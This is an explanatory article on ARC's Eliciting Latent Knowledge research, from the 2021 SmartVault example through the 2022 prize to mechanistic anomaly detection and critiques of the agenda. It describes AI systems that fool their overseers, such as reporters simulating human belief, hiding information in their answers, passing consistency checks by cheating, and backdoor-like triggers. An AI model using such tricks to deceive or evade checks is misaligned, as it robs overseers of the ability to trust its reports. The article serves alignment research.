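# Eliciting latent knowledge: getting an AI to report what it knows

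## The problem ARC posed in December 2021, and why better training data does not solve it

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to tell people what it knows about the world when they cannot check the answer. "Latent" knowledge is information that shapes a model's outputs without appearing in them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gave the problem its name and standard example. ARC is a non-profit that studies how to align future machine learning systems with human interests.

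Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and elsewhere had already spent about ten years on a closely related problem, "ontology identification", which is how to match an AI's model of the world with a human's so that goals people state in their own terms still refer to something in the AI's model. Christiano and colleagues credit that work and describe their own contribution as a more precise statement of the problem and of why it looks hard.

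### The SmartVault

In ARC's example, a diamond is kept in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the machinery well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI operates it. The AI's central component is the predictor, a trained model that uses camera footage and a possible sequence of actions to forecast what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People rate the forecast videos, another model learns to predict the ratings, and a search procedure looks for actions whose forecast video would score well.

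People can follow some action sequences, but many are too complicated, and people can judge those only by the forecast video. Suppose one of these complicated sequences lets a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or puts a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera. The search procedure selects that sequence because the forecast video looks perfect.

Extra cameras would help, and ARC thinks installing them is sensible, but an elaborate enough plan might defeat them all at once. The owner would also be using them to protect the diamond from the security system itself. Sending someone to check on the diamond could fail too in the extreme case, because a powerful AI could incapacitate the inspector and forge the report. People could decline to build AI that picks plans they cannot follow, but ARC fears that such systems will work so well that someone will build them anyway.

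The predictor has to represent internally that a screen has gone up in order to forecast correctly what the camera will show afterward. If the owner could ask "Is the diamond still in the room?" and get an answer based on that information, a "no" would be enough to reject the plan, even if the owner did not understand how the trick worked.

Engineers therefore attach a reporter, an added part of the model that answers questions using the predictor's internal computation. The obvious way to train it, which ARC calls the baseline, uses only questions that people can answer with confidence. A weak AI runs the vault for a while, and people can label these episodes because its actions are easy to follow and any tampering is clumsy. The reporter learns to match the labels, and the engineers hope it will keep answering honestly when a stronger AI takes over. Christiano and colleagues found this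 plausible at first sight because the predictor already understands the scene, and putting that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer.

### Direct translator and human simulator

To see how the baseline could fail, one has to say something about how the predictor works inside. ARC's test case supposes that it uses a Bayes net, a model of the world as variables linked by arrows that show which depends on which. Each variable has a probability distribution given the variables that point to it, and multiplying these together gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

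P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

One variable might be the voltage on a wire, and another whether the diamond is in the room. The predictor fixes two of them, the first part of the video and the actions, then computes the probabilities of the rest and uses them to predict the second part of the video. People also have a Bayes net, but with different variables. They watch the whole video, look at the actions, infer what probably happened and answer questions from that.

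Two different reporters would do well in training, the direct translator and the human simulator. The direct translator converts what the predictor has inferred into human concepts. For example, a person might have a variable for the diamond's location with the values "inside the SmartVault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor has a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The translator goes through the points, finds the diamond and sets the human variable accordingly. The human simulator uses only the video and the actions, and computes what a person would conclude from them. If *z* stands for everything the predictor has inferred, *v* for the video, *a* for the actions and *h* for the human variables, the translator computes *h* as a function of *z*, and the simulator computes P_human(*h* | *v*, *a*).

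Here is how each would answer the question "Is the diamond in the room?"

| Scenario | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it reliably? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | The diamond on its pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Visible theft | A thief carrying the diamond away | No | No | Yes |
| Obvious tampering, diamond gone | A picture of the diamond, with the edge of the screen in view | No | No | Yes |
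| Undetectable tampering, diamond gone | A flawless picture of the diamond | No | **Yes** | No |

The training set contains only cases like the first three, and on those the two reporters have the same loss (the measure of error that training reduces). Gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's parameters to lower the loss, could therefore arrive at either. If it arrives at the human simulator, the search procedure again favours plans that fool people. The labels don't determine which reporter training produces, though this doesn't show that the baseline would go wrong in practice.

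Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse, because the human simulator reproduces them and the direct translator does not. Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier treated such mistakes as the main difficulty. ARC set them aside because several remedies look promising: penalising only answers that a person is sure are wrong, training an AI critic to point out how the person might be mistaken, and rechecking the few examples that most influence the reporter. Even an error rate of one in a billion seemed achievable to Christiano and colleagues, but the two reporters would still do equally well in training if the labels were flawless.

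ARC grants that no real neural network is a tidy Bayes net, but argues that a sound training method should not fail just because the predictor happens to be tidy, and that a messy predictor will probably do something like Bayesian inference some of the time. For readers who find the diamond story too loose, the report works through a case in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor models individual cells. People see only the total number of live cells in blocks of 1,000 by 1,000, and from changes in those totals they have come to believe in "objects", such as one of size five that drifts diagonally. When asked whether such an object is at a given place and time, the direct translator adds up the probability of every cell history that has the matching pattern there. The human simulator computes the totals that people would see and applies people's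 own inference to them.

### What would count as a solution

ARC states the requirements relative to an "unaligned benchmark", which consists of an architecture, a loss, and the model that results from minimising that loss without regard for honesty. A solution modifies both the architecture and the training procedure. The modified architecture has the same inputs and outputs, but can also answer a natural-language question at the end. Training must use a similar amount of computation, and the new model must run in similar time. Its loss must be close to the benchmark's when nobody asks it a question, and it must never give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another.

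The limits on cost and performance rule out the easy solutions. An honest system that costs many times more to train, or predicts much worse, would lose to the dishonest one in the market, so the danger would remain.

Christiano and colleagues do not formally define what it means for a model to "know" something, but they offer informal tests. The question must concern something definite in the world, with observable effects that people roughly understand, and the two possible answers must be very different. The model must understand how people use the relevant words well enough to predict what they would say about hypothetical cases. Finally, the fact must matter to the model's main task, meaning that some feature of its computation tracks the fact, this tracking lowers its loss, and the model does well on the input in question because the better answer is the true one. A predictor that forecasts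 the picture on a thief's screen while its reporter denies any theft passes every test. ARC does not claim that these conditions are necessary for knowledge, and it leaves the final verdict to human judgement. This is not a serious gap, because the failures ARC found were blatant rather than borderline.

The problem is also "narrow" in that it covers only questions that already mean something to the person asking and have a clear answer for anyone who understood what was going on. Suppose an AI models the world as fluctuating physical fields, and someone asks whether this is the chair they sat on a minute ago. If a stranger has swapped the chair for a lookalike, it is plainly wrong to answer that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. The AI does not have to explain its fields or decide what would make a chair the same chair after years of repairs. Its answers may attribute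 events beyond human understanding to chance.

ARC thinks narrow answers might be enough for safety, though the case for this is much weaker than the case for starting with narrow questions. It reasons that whether people are alive, fed and free to think is a concrete question, and that those people can leave harder questions about what a good future contains to their wiser successors. But narrow ELK could miss subtle manipulation. For example, an advertisement might lead someone to become devoted to making paperclips five years later, without the person ever recognising anything as manipulation. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing this outcome with the many other futures that looked equally good to the person beforehand, in most of which the person doesn't care about paperclips. They call this a best guess, and it may require answers to "what if" questions that a solution to ELK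 would not supply.

### The builder-breaker game

ARC tests proposals on paper, in a game between two roles that one researcher can play alone. A round goes like this:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a possible world in which it might fail, including how the predictor works there.
3. The builder describes the reporter that the strategy should produce in that world.
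4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.
5. The builder may argue that the scenario is incoherent, or that training would find the good reporter after all.

The breaker keeps looking for scenarios until one defeats the builder's strategy, and then the builder needs a new strategy. The human simulator defeated the baseline in one such round. A counterexample need not be likely, but it must involve a model that understands the question, gives a clearly wrong answer, and has the right answer in the sense just described.

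Outsiders find that last rule strange. ARC defends it by arguing that a method that relies on people being able to catch the AI out may work well up to roughly human ability and then fail quickly, with little warning and little time to find a replacement. A method that works whatever the model has learned would not carry this risk. The rule also makes research faster, because it is easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to establish how it behaves in practice, and simple imaginary cases count as failures.

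In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) responds to the objection that the failure stories involve unrealistically simple minds. He expects powerful models to take steps that resemble logical deduction or Bayesian updating, even if the whole is far messier, and he knew of no alignment scheme that works *because* a model is complicated. In the comments, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked how compelling a failure story has to be before one abandons an algorithm. Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows otherwise. Because that bar is so low, a strategy rejected this way may still work well for the systems people actually build.

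In 2026, the Alignment Research Center's homepage still refers readers to the 2021 report for its agenda and method. ARC acknowledges there that its theoretical approach may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models, but the approach lets it consider many ideas quickly. Christiano wanted theory and experiments to run in parallel, and thought there was perhaps an even chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and only empirical work would matter. He put the chance that a worst-case solution to ELK exists at about 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. In his essay, he attributed similar odds for alignment as a whole largely to "a soup of optimistic intuitions".

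### Three attempts at better data

The baseline fails because its labels record only what people believe after watching the video. The natural fix is to find cases where an observer would be wrong but someone else knows the truth, and to reward the reporter for giving the true answer.

**A human operator labels their own tricks.** A trusted person runs the vault by hand, tries to fool the people watching, and then writes down what really happened. Suppose a person could think of a hundred flaws in the camera software. The operator considers numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan on number 9. An observer reviewing the footage thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no trace of them, and concludes that all is well. A reporter that simulates this observer gives the wrong answer and is penalized in training, while the direct translator gives the right one.

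The breaker responds with a more diligent simulator. Everything the operator did still makes sense within the human Bayes net, and the observer would have followed the plan if the operator had explained it. A reporter could therefore reason in human terms, but far more thoroughly than any person, and check all hundred flaws. Perfect inference is computationally out of reach, since it would include breaking codes, but the reporter only has to do as well as the predictor. If the predictor correctly forecast a normal-looking video after the operator's hack, it must have identified the hack, and a reporter making the same effort can identify it too. If the predictor missed the hack, the direct translator also gets the answer wrong. No training example therefore separates the diligent simulator from the direct translator. Later the AI finds an attack that corrupts the computer's memory through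 an effect in transistors that no human physicist knows about. The diligent simulator has no concept for the attack, so it reports that the diamond is safe.

**AI helps people understand more.** If people don't know the relevant physics, perhaps AI assistants can teach it to them. Proposals for training such assistants safely include debate and iterated amplification, which break a hard task into pieces small enough for a person to check. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these work, and that the assistants do science and honestly explain what they find. An operator taught this way could devise tricks outside the old human Bayes net, and the diligent simulator from the previous round would mislabel them.

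In the counterexample, science needs more computation than gradient descent to reach the same knowledge. Gradient descent built the predictor's model because it fitted the data, while science builds models by steps that people can follow, and there is no reason to expect the two to need the same amount. ARC's example is AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A model that could also explain why a given protein folds as it does might well take much more computation to train. A solution can't use much more computation than the benchmark, so the assistants may be unable to teach people everything the predictor knows. A reporter that reasons as well as possible within the best human understanding achievable under that limit then passes every test, but fails when the AI exploits something people haven't learned. A builder could answer the counterexample by showing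 that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can learn with a similar amount of computation, but ARC did not see how to show this.

**People adopt the best available model.** If gradient descent is so efficient at finding good models, people might use it to improve their own. Imitative generalization, a speculative proposal, searches over possible changes to the human Bayes net. It learns to predict what forecasts a person would make after adopting each change, and looks for the change that makes those forecasts most accurate, with a penalty for changes the person finds improbable. The operator then runs the vault and labels the results using a model as good as the predictor's. Ideally, the search would add, say, a better theory of transistors and leave the concepts "diamond" and "robber" unchanged.

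In the worst case it throws them out. The model that predicts best may have no variable for a diamond, or may use the same label with a different meaning. A person who adopts that model can predict the video very well and still be unable to say whether anyone has stolen anything. This is ontology mismatch, in which the AI models the world using concepts that do not match human ones. Christiano's essay has an earlier version of the story, which also illustrates the game's fifth step. There the AI simulates the world atom by atom and predicts the video from the simulation. Facts about how atoms make up diamonds would not make the prediction more accurate and would make the model less probable, so the search leaves them out. Christiano found this story impossible, because a computer cannot simulate in full detail a world that contains the computer. But the counterexample stood, because the same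 difficulty arises without that contradiction if the model is only somewhat lower-level than the human one, or simply alien.

An AI that models the world as atoms is a clear illustration of ontology mismatch, but ARC doubted that real mismatches would look like that. An AI might instead predict events using high-level principles of social behaviour that never mention an individual's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues worried most about a model too messy to describe cleanly at any level, and they pointed to the parts of large language models that nobody could interpret. They were unsure whether ontology mismatch made up 50% of ELK's remaining difficulty or 5%, and thought much of the rest might come from predictors that run their own learning or planning processes. Still, *ARC's first technical report*, the notice announcing the publication, described the core difficulty as learning to map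 between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

It may still be possible to resolve a mismatch. Suppose aliens who simulate our universe gave us their code and enough computing power to run it and see ourselves in it. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to write that code, but only a few years to work out which parts of it correspond to tables and people, and the right correspondence might be obvious once someone found it. But ARC wanted a procedure for recognising the right correspondence in any model, and had none. Without one, people can only label the cases they understand and search for a reporter that fits those labels, and a human simulator fits them too. The remaining option was to penalise the reporter based on how it computes its answers.

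## Penalties on dishonest reporters, and the 2022 prize

When the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers to every training question, the answers cannot determine which of them training produces. Other features of the reporters might, such as how large they are, how long they run, or which parts of the predictor they read. Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for a regularizer, a penalty that engineers add in training to favour one kind of model among those that fit the data equally well. Training then minimises

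total loss = answer loss + λ × penalty

where the answer loss measures how wrong the reporter's answers look to a person, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. If the labels are flawless, both reporters have the same answer loss, and training favours the one with the smaller penalty. ARC tried five penalties and found a counterexample to each, though it thought two of the counterexamples were weak.

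The assumption of flawless labels matters because the human simulator reproduces people's mistakes. If the labels contain even one systematic error, the simulator has a lower answer loss than the direct translator.

A good regularizer would tolerate some errors in the labels. Suppose, for illustration, that the penalty term is 0.001 lower for the translator than for the human simulator, and that each wrong label adds 1 to the translator's loss, which is then averaged over all the questions. The translator still has the lower total loss if fewer than one label in 1,000 is wrong. ARC put off the problem of label quality partly because it did not know how large this margin could be. Needing fewer training examples would also help, since a small set is easier to keep free of errors. But one way to need fewer is to let the reporter share parameters with the predictor. The predictor already contains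 a model of how people think, which a human simulator could reuse.

### Complexity

A human simulator has to contain a whole human model of the world, including every concept, the relations among them and a method of inference. A direct translator needs only a rule for finding each concept in the predictor. That sounds simpler, so a penalty on complexity, such as the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters, might select the translator. Engineers could also train a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamond is. The translator would then need rules for only a few concepts, while the simulator would still need the whole human model.

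The counterexample is a very large predictor. The simulator's size depends only on the human model, so it stays the same as the predictor grows, while the translator may have to grow too. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that the simulator needs 10 million parameters and the translator needs one parameter for every 100 variables in the predictor.

| Variables in the predictor | Direct translator | Human simulator | Penalty favours |
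|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1 million | 10 million | Direct translator |
| 1 billion | 10 million | 10 million | Neither |
| 10 billion | 100 million | 10 million | **Human simulator** |

Asking a narrower question only moves the crossover point further out.

ARC gives the example of a reporter that must state how many people are in a room. The translation gets longer as the predictor goes from modelling solid bodies to modelling molecules, then atoms, then fields. Christiano and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic and could not go on forever, because the physical world has finite complexity. In their more exact Game of Life case, the translator must store the full pattern of live cells for each object that people recognise, so its size grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator stores only the rules for how objects behave, which grow more slowly. If the objects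 are large enough, the translator is more complex than the simulator.

### Computation time

ARC considered penalising reporters for the time they take, because the human simulator has to do inference across the human Bayes net to answer even one question, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already inferred. A large predictor seems to defeat this penalty too, because if it has 10¹³ variables, almost any answer may require reading a great many of them. But unlike its size, the simulator's running time is not fixed. It has to infer as much as it can from the video, which can take a great deal of computation. The translator reuses the predictor's inferences instead, and the time this saves may grow with the predictor.

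The counterexample assumes the inference problems in the training set are fairly easy. Problems that the predictor can't solve either, such as breaking codes, don't help the translator. Only questions that are hard to answer from the video but that the predictor has already answered help it, and only if there is no easier way to save time than translating.

Christiano and colleagues thought this counterexample left much more hope than the earlier ones, because they could not rule out that someone would find a suitable dataset. They would also have accepted a reporter that was not fully honest. If the reporter with the lowest penalty used direct translation as one step among several, engineers might be able to extract that step and use it alone.

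### Which parts of the predictor the reporter uses

The predictor computes the forecast video last, "downstream" of everything else. A reporter that needs the finished video to say where the diamond is looks suspicious, because the predictor had to compute what happened to the diamond before producing the video. ARC's third penalty penalizes the reporter for all the computation behind the internal values it reads, and for its own computation. Without the second part, the reporter could avoid the penalty by reading only the predictor's inputs and redoing the rest of the computation itself.

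Suppose a thief puts a screen in front of the camera, takes the diamond and leaves, and later the screen tears in full view. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has predicted the theft. The simulator has to wait until the predictor has also predicted the tear, because what a viewer will believe depends on whether the screen tears.

In the counterexample, a skilled thief first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will go through with the theft only if nobody can detect it. At that point, it is still unclear whether the thief will take the diamond, but it is already clear that no viewer will think so. A reporter could therefore answer "yes" as soon as it finds either that the diamond will be safe or that people will believe it is. This is faster than waiting to learn whether the diamond will be safe, and the penalty favours the shortcut if it ever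 saves time in training.

ARC also suggested a penalty proportional to the logarithm of the number of predictors a reporter works with. A translator fits one particular predictor. It might detect the diamond by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, a test that would produce nonsense with a different predictor. The human simulator needs only the video and the actions, so it works with any predictor that represents those in the same way. The rationale for the penalty is that a translator contains a lot of information about its predictor, as a dictionary does about a foreign language. The translator's parameters could therefore help specify the predictor, so that the two together take up less space.

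A human simulator can escape this penalty by storing a description of the right predictor, making a few spot checks, and producing gibberish if anything differs, so that it works with only one predictor. The checks take little time, and the description takes few parameters if the predictor is simple to describe. Even an enormous predictor can be simple to describe, for example if it simulates physics by applying the same few laws to every atom. However, Christiano and colleagues noted that such a predictor also needs starting conditions, which include everything it knows about human psychology. They doubted that this would save the penalty but did not consider the question settled.

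### Consistency across inputs

The fifth penalty compares a reporter's answers across many inputs, because a person who sees only one answer at a time may find nothing wrong with it. If two episodes are nearly identical but the tampering is visible in only one, a reporter that mentions tampering only in that one is probably a human simulator.

ARC also worked out a subtler case. A robber will take the diamond unless the SmartVault prevents it. The vault has, over some set of inputs, a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing looks wrong. Some action sequences have a harmless-looking feature, such as reading the same memory location repeatedly. The predictor has learned that this can corrupt the camera, so it predicts a 49% chance of tampering when the feature is present. People notice the feature but don't know what it does, so they still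 put the chance at 1%.

The predictor therefore assigns a probability of about 50% to the diamond *looking* safe when the feature is present. The simulator gets that 50% from the forecast videos and interprets each video as a person would. A person considers tampering and a successful defence equally likely, so the simulator assigns about 25% to each.

| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if the two were independent |
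|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | Under 1% | 6% |

In the simulator's answers, tampering and safety almost never occur together, because either one is enough to explain the video. This negative correlation results from human inference, and training can penalise it.

The counterexample is a reporter that starts from the human simulator's answers, works out which correlations people will check, and adjusts the answers to pass those checks. Most of this work depends on the human model, so it takes little computation compared with translating from a huge predictor. The reporter also has to find out which way people are wrong about the feature, but a model only twice the size of the human one might be enough for that. ARC suspected that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise consistency checks alone would be enough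 to establish the truth.

Still, Christiano and colleagues called this argument "very far from watertight". If training picks the inputs to compare at random, a cheating reporter can't predict which other answers its own must agree with, and answering honestly might be the easiest way to stay consistent. They pointed to a related result from complexity theory, that a weak verifier can check far more claims by questioning two powerful provers that cannot communicate than by questioning one.

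A penalty that fails in the worst case may still help in practice. If ARC had to deal with a powerful AI at short notice, it would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering, so one honest reporter would be enough. ARC expected this approach to break down for models large enough to run their own learning or planning processes.

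### The prize

In January and February 2022, ARC paid other people to play the builder, with a deadline of 15 February for proposals. Under the rules in Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a training strategy earned at least $5,000 if it survived every counterexample ARC had already described, even if a new one would defeat it. The top prize of $50,000 was for a strategy that ARC had not considered and that either looked promising enough or required a new idea to defeat.

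Entrants had to assume every worst case at once. The predictor could be arbitrarily large yet simpler to describe than the human model, it could compute what people would believe before it computed the truth, and some tampering might be impossible to detect, whatever anyone did afterwards. ARC advised entrants that better data alone would probably not work, and that the loss should depend on the model's internal structure as well as its behaviour.

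The first round of the prize covered 30 proposals from 25 people. The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *ELK First Round Contest Winners* announced $70,000 for eight people, though the list has only seven names. A further $15,000 would have gone to Holden Karnofsky, but he was ineligible because he was on ARC's board.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results* of March 2022. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 prize. Several entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered.

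The largest group of winners wanted to reward the reporter for being useful to a second AI, which might, for example, read the reporter's answers and try to reconstruct the predictor's internal state. A human simulator's answers add no information to the video, so they should be little help. But a reporter can hide information in its choice of words. Entrants responded by restricting the possible answers and requiring them to be consistent. In ARC's harder counterexample, the reporter hides the information in its answers about facts the video doesn't settle, such as what is happening on the dark side of the Moon. Engineers can leave out irrelevant questions, but the video also doesn't settle whether anyone has tampered with the camera. The reporter could use its answer to that question to encode information, regardless of whether the answer is true.

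Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the first round, proposed that the reporter's answers should change gradually. In one example, the screen goes up faster in each of a series of thefts, until in the tenth it goes up between two frames of the video. The tenth theft is almost identical to the ninth, so the translator's answer barely changes, but the simulator's answer switches from "stolen" to "safe". Training could penalise large changes in the answers when the predictor's internal state has changed only slightly. This fails if a small change in that state can represent a large change in the world. For example, a predictor might store its beliefs as sentences, where adding the word "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning.

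Other winners proposed training a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors and penalising the difference between each reporter and the next. Machine learning researchers often hope for something similar, that a system honest early in training will stay honest because staying honest takes only small updates. Alignment Research Center replied that a predictor may acquire an entirely new way of modelling the world, as if it had been tracking objects in the Game of Life and then began tracking cells. The new method may have little influence on the forecasts at first, but the reporter still needs a complete new translator for it. Adding a human simulator for that part could change the reporter less, and the reporter would then be honest about only some of what the predictor knows.

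### Editing the predictor's state

Abram Demski proposed using the reporter to make changes inside the predictor. One round of training would go like this:

1. A person questions the reporter about an ordinary episode.
2. The person picks a question and a different answer, such as "No" to "Is the diamond in the room?"
3. A search finds the smallest change to the predictor's internal state that makes the reporter give the new answer.
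4. The predictor recomputes everything that depends on what changed.
5. The reporter answers further questions about the altered state, and the person judges whether the answers are plausible.

This approach is attractive because the person chose the change, so they know something that need not appear in the video. Suppose they ask for a state in which the diamond is gone but the video is the same. A simple human simulator uses only the video and the actions, so its answer cannot change, while the direct translator's answer changes with the predictor's information about the diamond. Unlike earlier attempts to trick the simulator, this one does not rely on a human operator who could carry out the trick in a real vault.

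The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gave two counterexamples. First, the information behind an answer may be scattered across the predictor, in different places for different inputs, so no clean edit exists. Second, the reporter may treat one fixed part of the predictor's state as a signal. While that part looks normal, the reporter simulates a person watching the video. If something has altered it, the reporter decodes the alteration as a message, such as "the diamond is gone", and simulates a person who has been told this. Writing the message takes a much smaller change than a realistic edit, so the search in step 3 selects it, and the later answers pass every check. The proposal therefore needs a way to distinguish a real edit from a coded message, and ARC did not know of one that worked.

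### Whether penalties make the AI less competitive

ARC was not looking for solutions that avoid ontology mismatch by forcing the predictor to use human concepts. A participant in the discussion under *Prizes for ELK proposals* explained that the best model for prediction may be incomprehensible, so a developer who insists on familiar concepts may end up with a worse predictor and lose to one who doesn't. The same objection seems to apply to regularizers, since every penalty requires some sacrifice in training.

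But a penalty on the reporter need not affect the predictor. Under ARC's problem statement, engineers can train the predictor first, as they would have otherwise, and then add the reporter. The forecasts stay as good as before, and only the reporter needs extra compute. To take invented numbers again, if training the predictor takes 100 units of compute and training the reporter takes 10, a penalty that doubles the reporter's share raises the total from 110 to 120.

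This answers the objection only if the honest reporter requires few resources. According to Christiano and colleagues, the worst cases for ELK occur when finding human concepts in the predictor is more complex than the predictor itself, and then the reporter could require more resources than the predictor. The answer also does not cover proposals that retrain the predictor. Some prize entrants proposed having a model that reasons in human terms do part of the predictor's work, which could make the predictor's forecasts worse.

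### The forecasts of December 2021

Before the contest, ARC was fairly optimistic. It had at first thought the core problem was finding *any* loss that favored the direct translator over the human simulator. Several of its penalties could do that in the simplest cases, and it was no longer sure there was a fundamental obstacle. ARC was most excited about a still vague approach that would trace *why* a reporter's answers are consistent, and favor a reporter whose consistency comes from the predictor's own structure over one that searches for consistent answers.

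ARC expected to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards a clear understanding of why the problem is hard. Christiano gave a 50% chance of a worst-case solution and a 25% chance of major progress within a year, meaning progress that would change ARC's whole picture of the problem. Not all three authors shared these odds.

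## ARC's turn to explaining neural networks, 2022 to 2026

During 2022, ARC moved almost all of its work to asking *why* a reporter's answers are consistent, the approach that had excited it most a year earlier. ARC soon dropped the reporter from the plan. Christiano described the new version in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* in November 2022. The idea is to find out why the predictor normally forecasts a picture of the diamond, then check whether the same explanation accounts for the picture in each new case.

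### The usual reason for seeing a diamond

The predictor's forecast has a very specific pattern when it shows the diamond. Millions of pixels have to form the right image, the views from several camera angles have to match, and the diamond has to look the same from one moment to the next. Something in the predictor's weights produces this pattern. If the predictor simulates physics, the explanation might be that the diamond's atoms stay in a stable arrangement, so light reflects off them in the same way in every frame.

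If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the forecast still shows a diamond, but only because the robber built an object that reflects light in the same way. The stability of the diamond's atoms no longer explains the picture, even if the fake is an atom-for-atom replica. Normally the atoms stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, whereas here a large disturbance happened to leave an identical arrangement.

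Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging an output that looks normal but comes from a different mechanism than in training. It would replace the reporter, so engineers would no longer train a model to answer "Is the diamond in the room?" and hope that it had learned to translate the predictor's internal state rather than simulate a person. They would instead need a training set in which the diamond appears on camera and really is there, an explanation of the predictor's behaviour on that set, and a way to test whether the explanation covers a new case. The test would not depend on what a person would conclude from the video.

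In practice, the diamond may appear for many different reasons, and the training set may include a little tampering. ARC proposes choosing a small fraction ε that is larger than the share of training cases that could involve tampering. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the training cases might be the complete set of good ones, so the system flags a new picture if at least one such set fails to explain it. The table uses invented shares and an ε of 1%.

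| Why the diamond appears | Share of training cases | Share the other reasons explain | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 70% | 30% | No |
| The lock stops a thief | 29.9% | 70.1% | No |
| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.1% | 99.9% | Yes |
| A new kind of defence stops a thief | 0% | 100% | **Yes** |

The last row is a serious problem, because an AI that invents a better way to protect the diamond looks as suspicious as one that fakes the video. Christiano tentatively proposed adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond is safe, however the AI protected it, its presence causes both the picture and the plate's reading, whereas if a robber fakes both, the diamond's presence is not their common cause. A detector could therefore trace the two readings back to their nearest common cause. ARC put off working out the details until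 it knew what an explanation was.

### Estimating without proof

Nobody expects to prove that a network simulating physics will keep a diamond in place. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) looked instead at how mathematicians argue for conjectures they can't prove. Mathematicians often assume that two events are independent until they find a reason to think otherwise.

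Their main example is the number of twin primes, which are pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. A random number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N. If nothing is known about how the primality of x relates to that of x + 2, the first guess is

P(x and x + 2 are both prime) ≈ 1/ln N × 1/ln N

The guess then needs correcting for structure. Every prime above 2 is odd, so if x is prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate by a quarter, because a random number has a 2/3 chance of not being a multiple of 3, but when x is a prime above 3 the chance for x + 2 is only 1/2. After similar corrections for all the larger primes, the estimate is about 30% higher than the first guess. For x and x + 1 the first guess is the same, but one of the two is always even, so the correction rules out every pair except 2 and 3.

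A heuristic explanation of a neural network would work in the same way. It is a structured but unproved account of why the network behaves as it does, derived from its weights. It starts by treating the network's parts as unrelated, then corrects for the relations that turn up. To automate this, ARC wanted a "heuristic estimator", a program that takes a quantity and any number of arguments about it and returns a best guess at its value.

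An estimator that returns the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds is easy to write but gives bad estimates. Given two bits about which nobody can prove anything, it puts the probability that both are 1 at one half, when one quarter would be sensible. It also gives one half to each of the other three combinations, so the four probabilities add up to 2. Christiano, Neyman and Xu listed six properties that a good estimator should have, such as respecting proofs and being unaffected by irrelevant arguments, and knew of no estimator that had them all.

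### The 2024 agenda and Matolcsi's objections

By October 2024, ARC had dropped most of the approaches in its 2021 report, including the penalties on reporters. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* pairs ELK with a second goal, alignment robustness, which means that a model that behaves as intended in training continues to do so on unfamiliar inputs. ARC hoped that heuristic explanations would serve both goals. Such explanations might make possible both anomaly detection and low probability estimation, which means working out how often a model would do something so rare that ordinary tests never show it.

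ARC had tried this kind of estimation on language models with one to four layers. Its method, which examined the model's internals, did better than random sampling but worse than methods that search for inputs likely to trigger the rare output. In *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton nevertheless argued that examining internals is more promising. He gave the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032, which a search over inputs would expose only if it found the trigger.

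David Matolcsi, who worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025, explained in three posts in April and May 2025 why he doubted that ARC's ambitious plan could work. ARC announced the posts on its blog. According to Matolcsi, ARC's researchers usually gave the plan a 10–20% chance of success, and his own estimate was much lower.

Matolcsi worried most about whether explanations could be found at all. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words occurred together in its training data, and its weights contain no deeper reason. An explanation has to take some facts like this as given. But if it can also take as given that the model behaves nicely whenever someone asks it to, it is useless for detecting deception. Matolcsi did not see how to decide which facts an explanation could take as given.

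ARC's answer at the time was to allocate limited computing power to explaining whatever matters most, such as behaviour that could be catastrophic. Matolcsi doubted that anyone could define what matters. Suppose a deceptive model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two facts. A search that rewards good explanations might use up its computing power rediscovering Newton's law of gravity, which the model doesn't use, before it reaches the deception. One defender of the plan replied that ordinary training already determines which facts a model memorises and which it derives from others, without anyone writing a rule for it. Matolcsi countered that this works because training only has to produce a model that performs well, whereas the search for explanations must also uncover scheming, even where doing so makes the explanation no simpler and no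 better at predicting performance.

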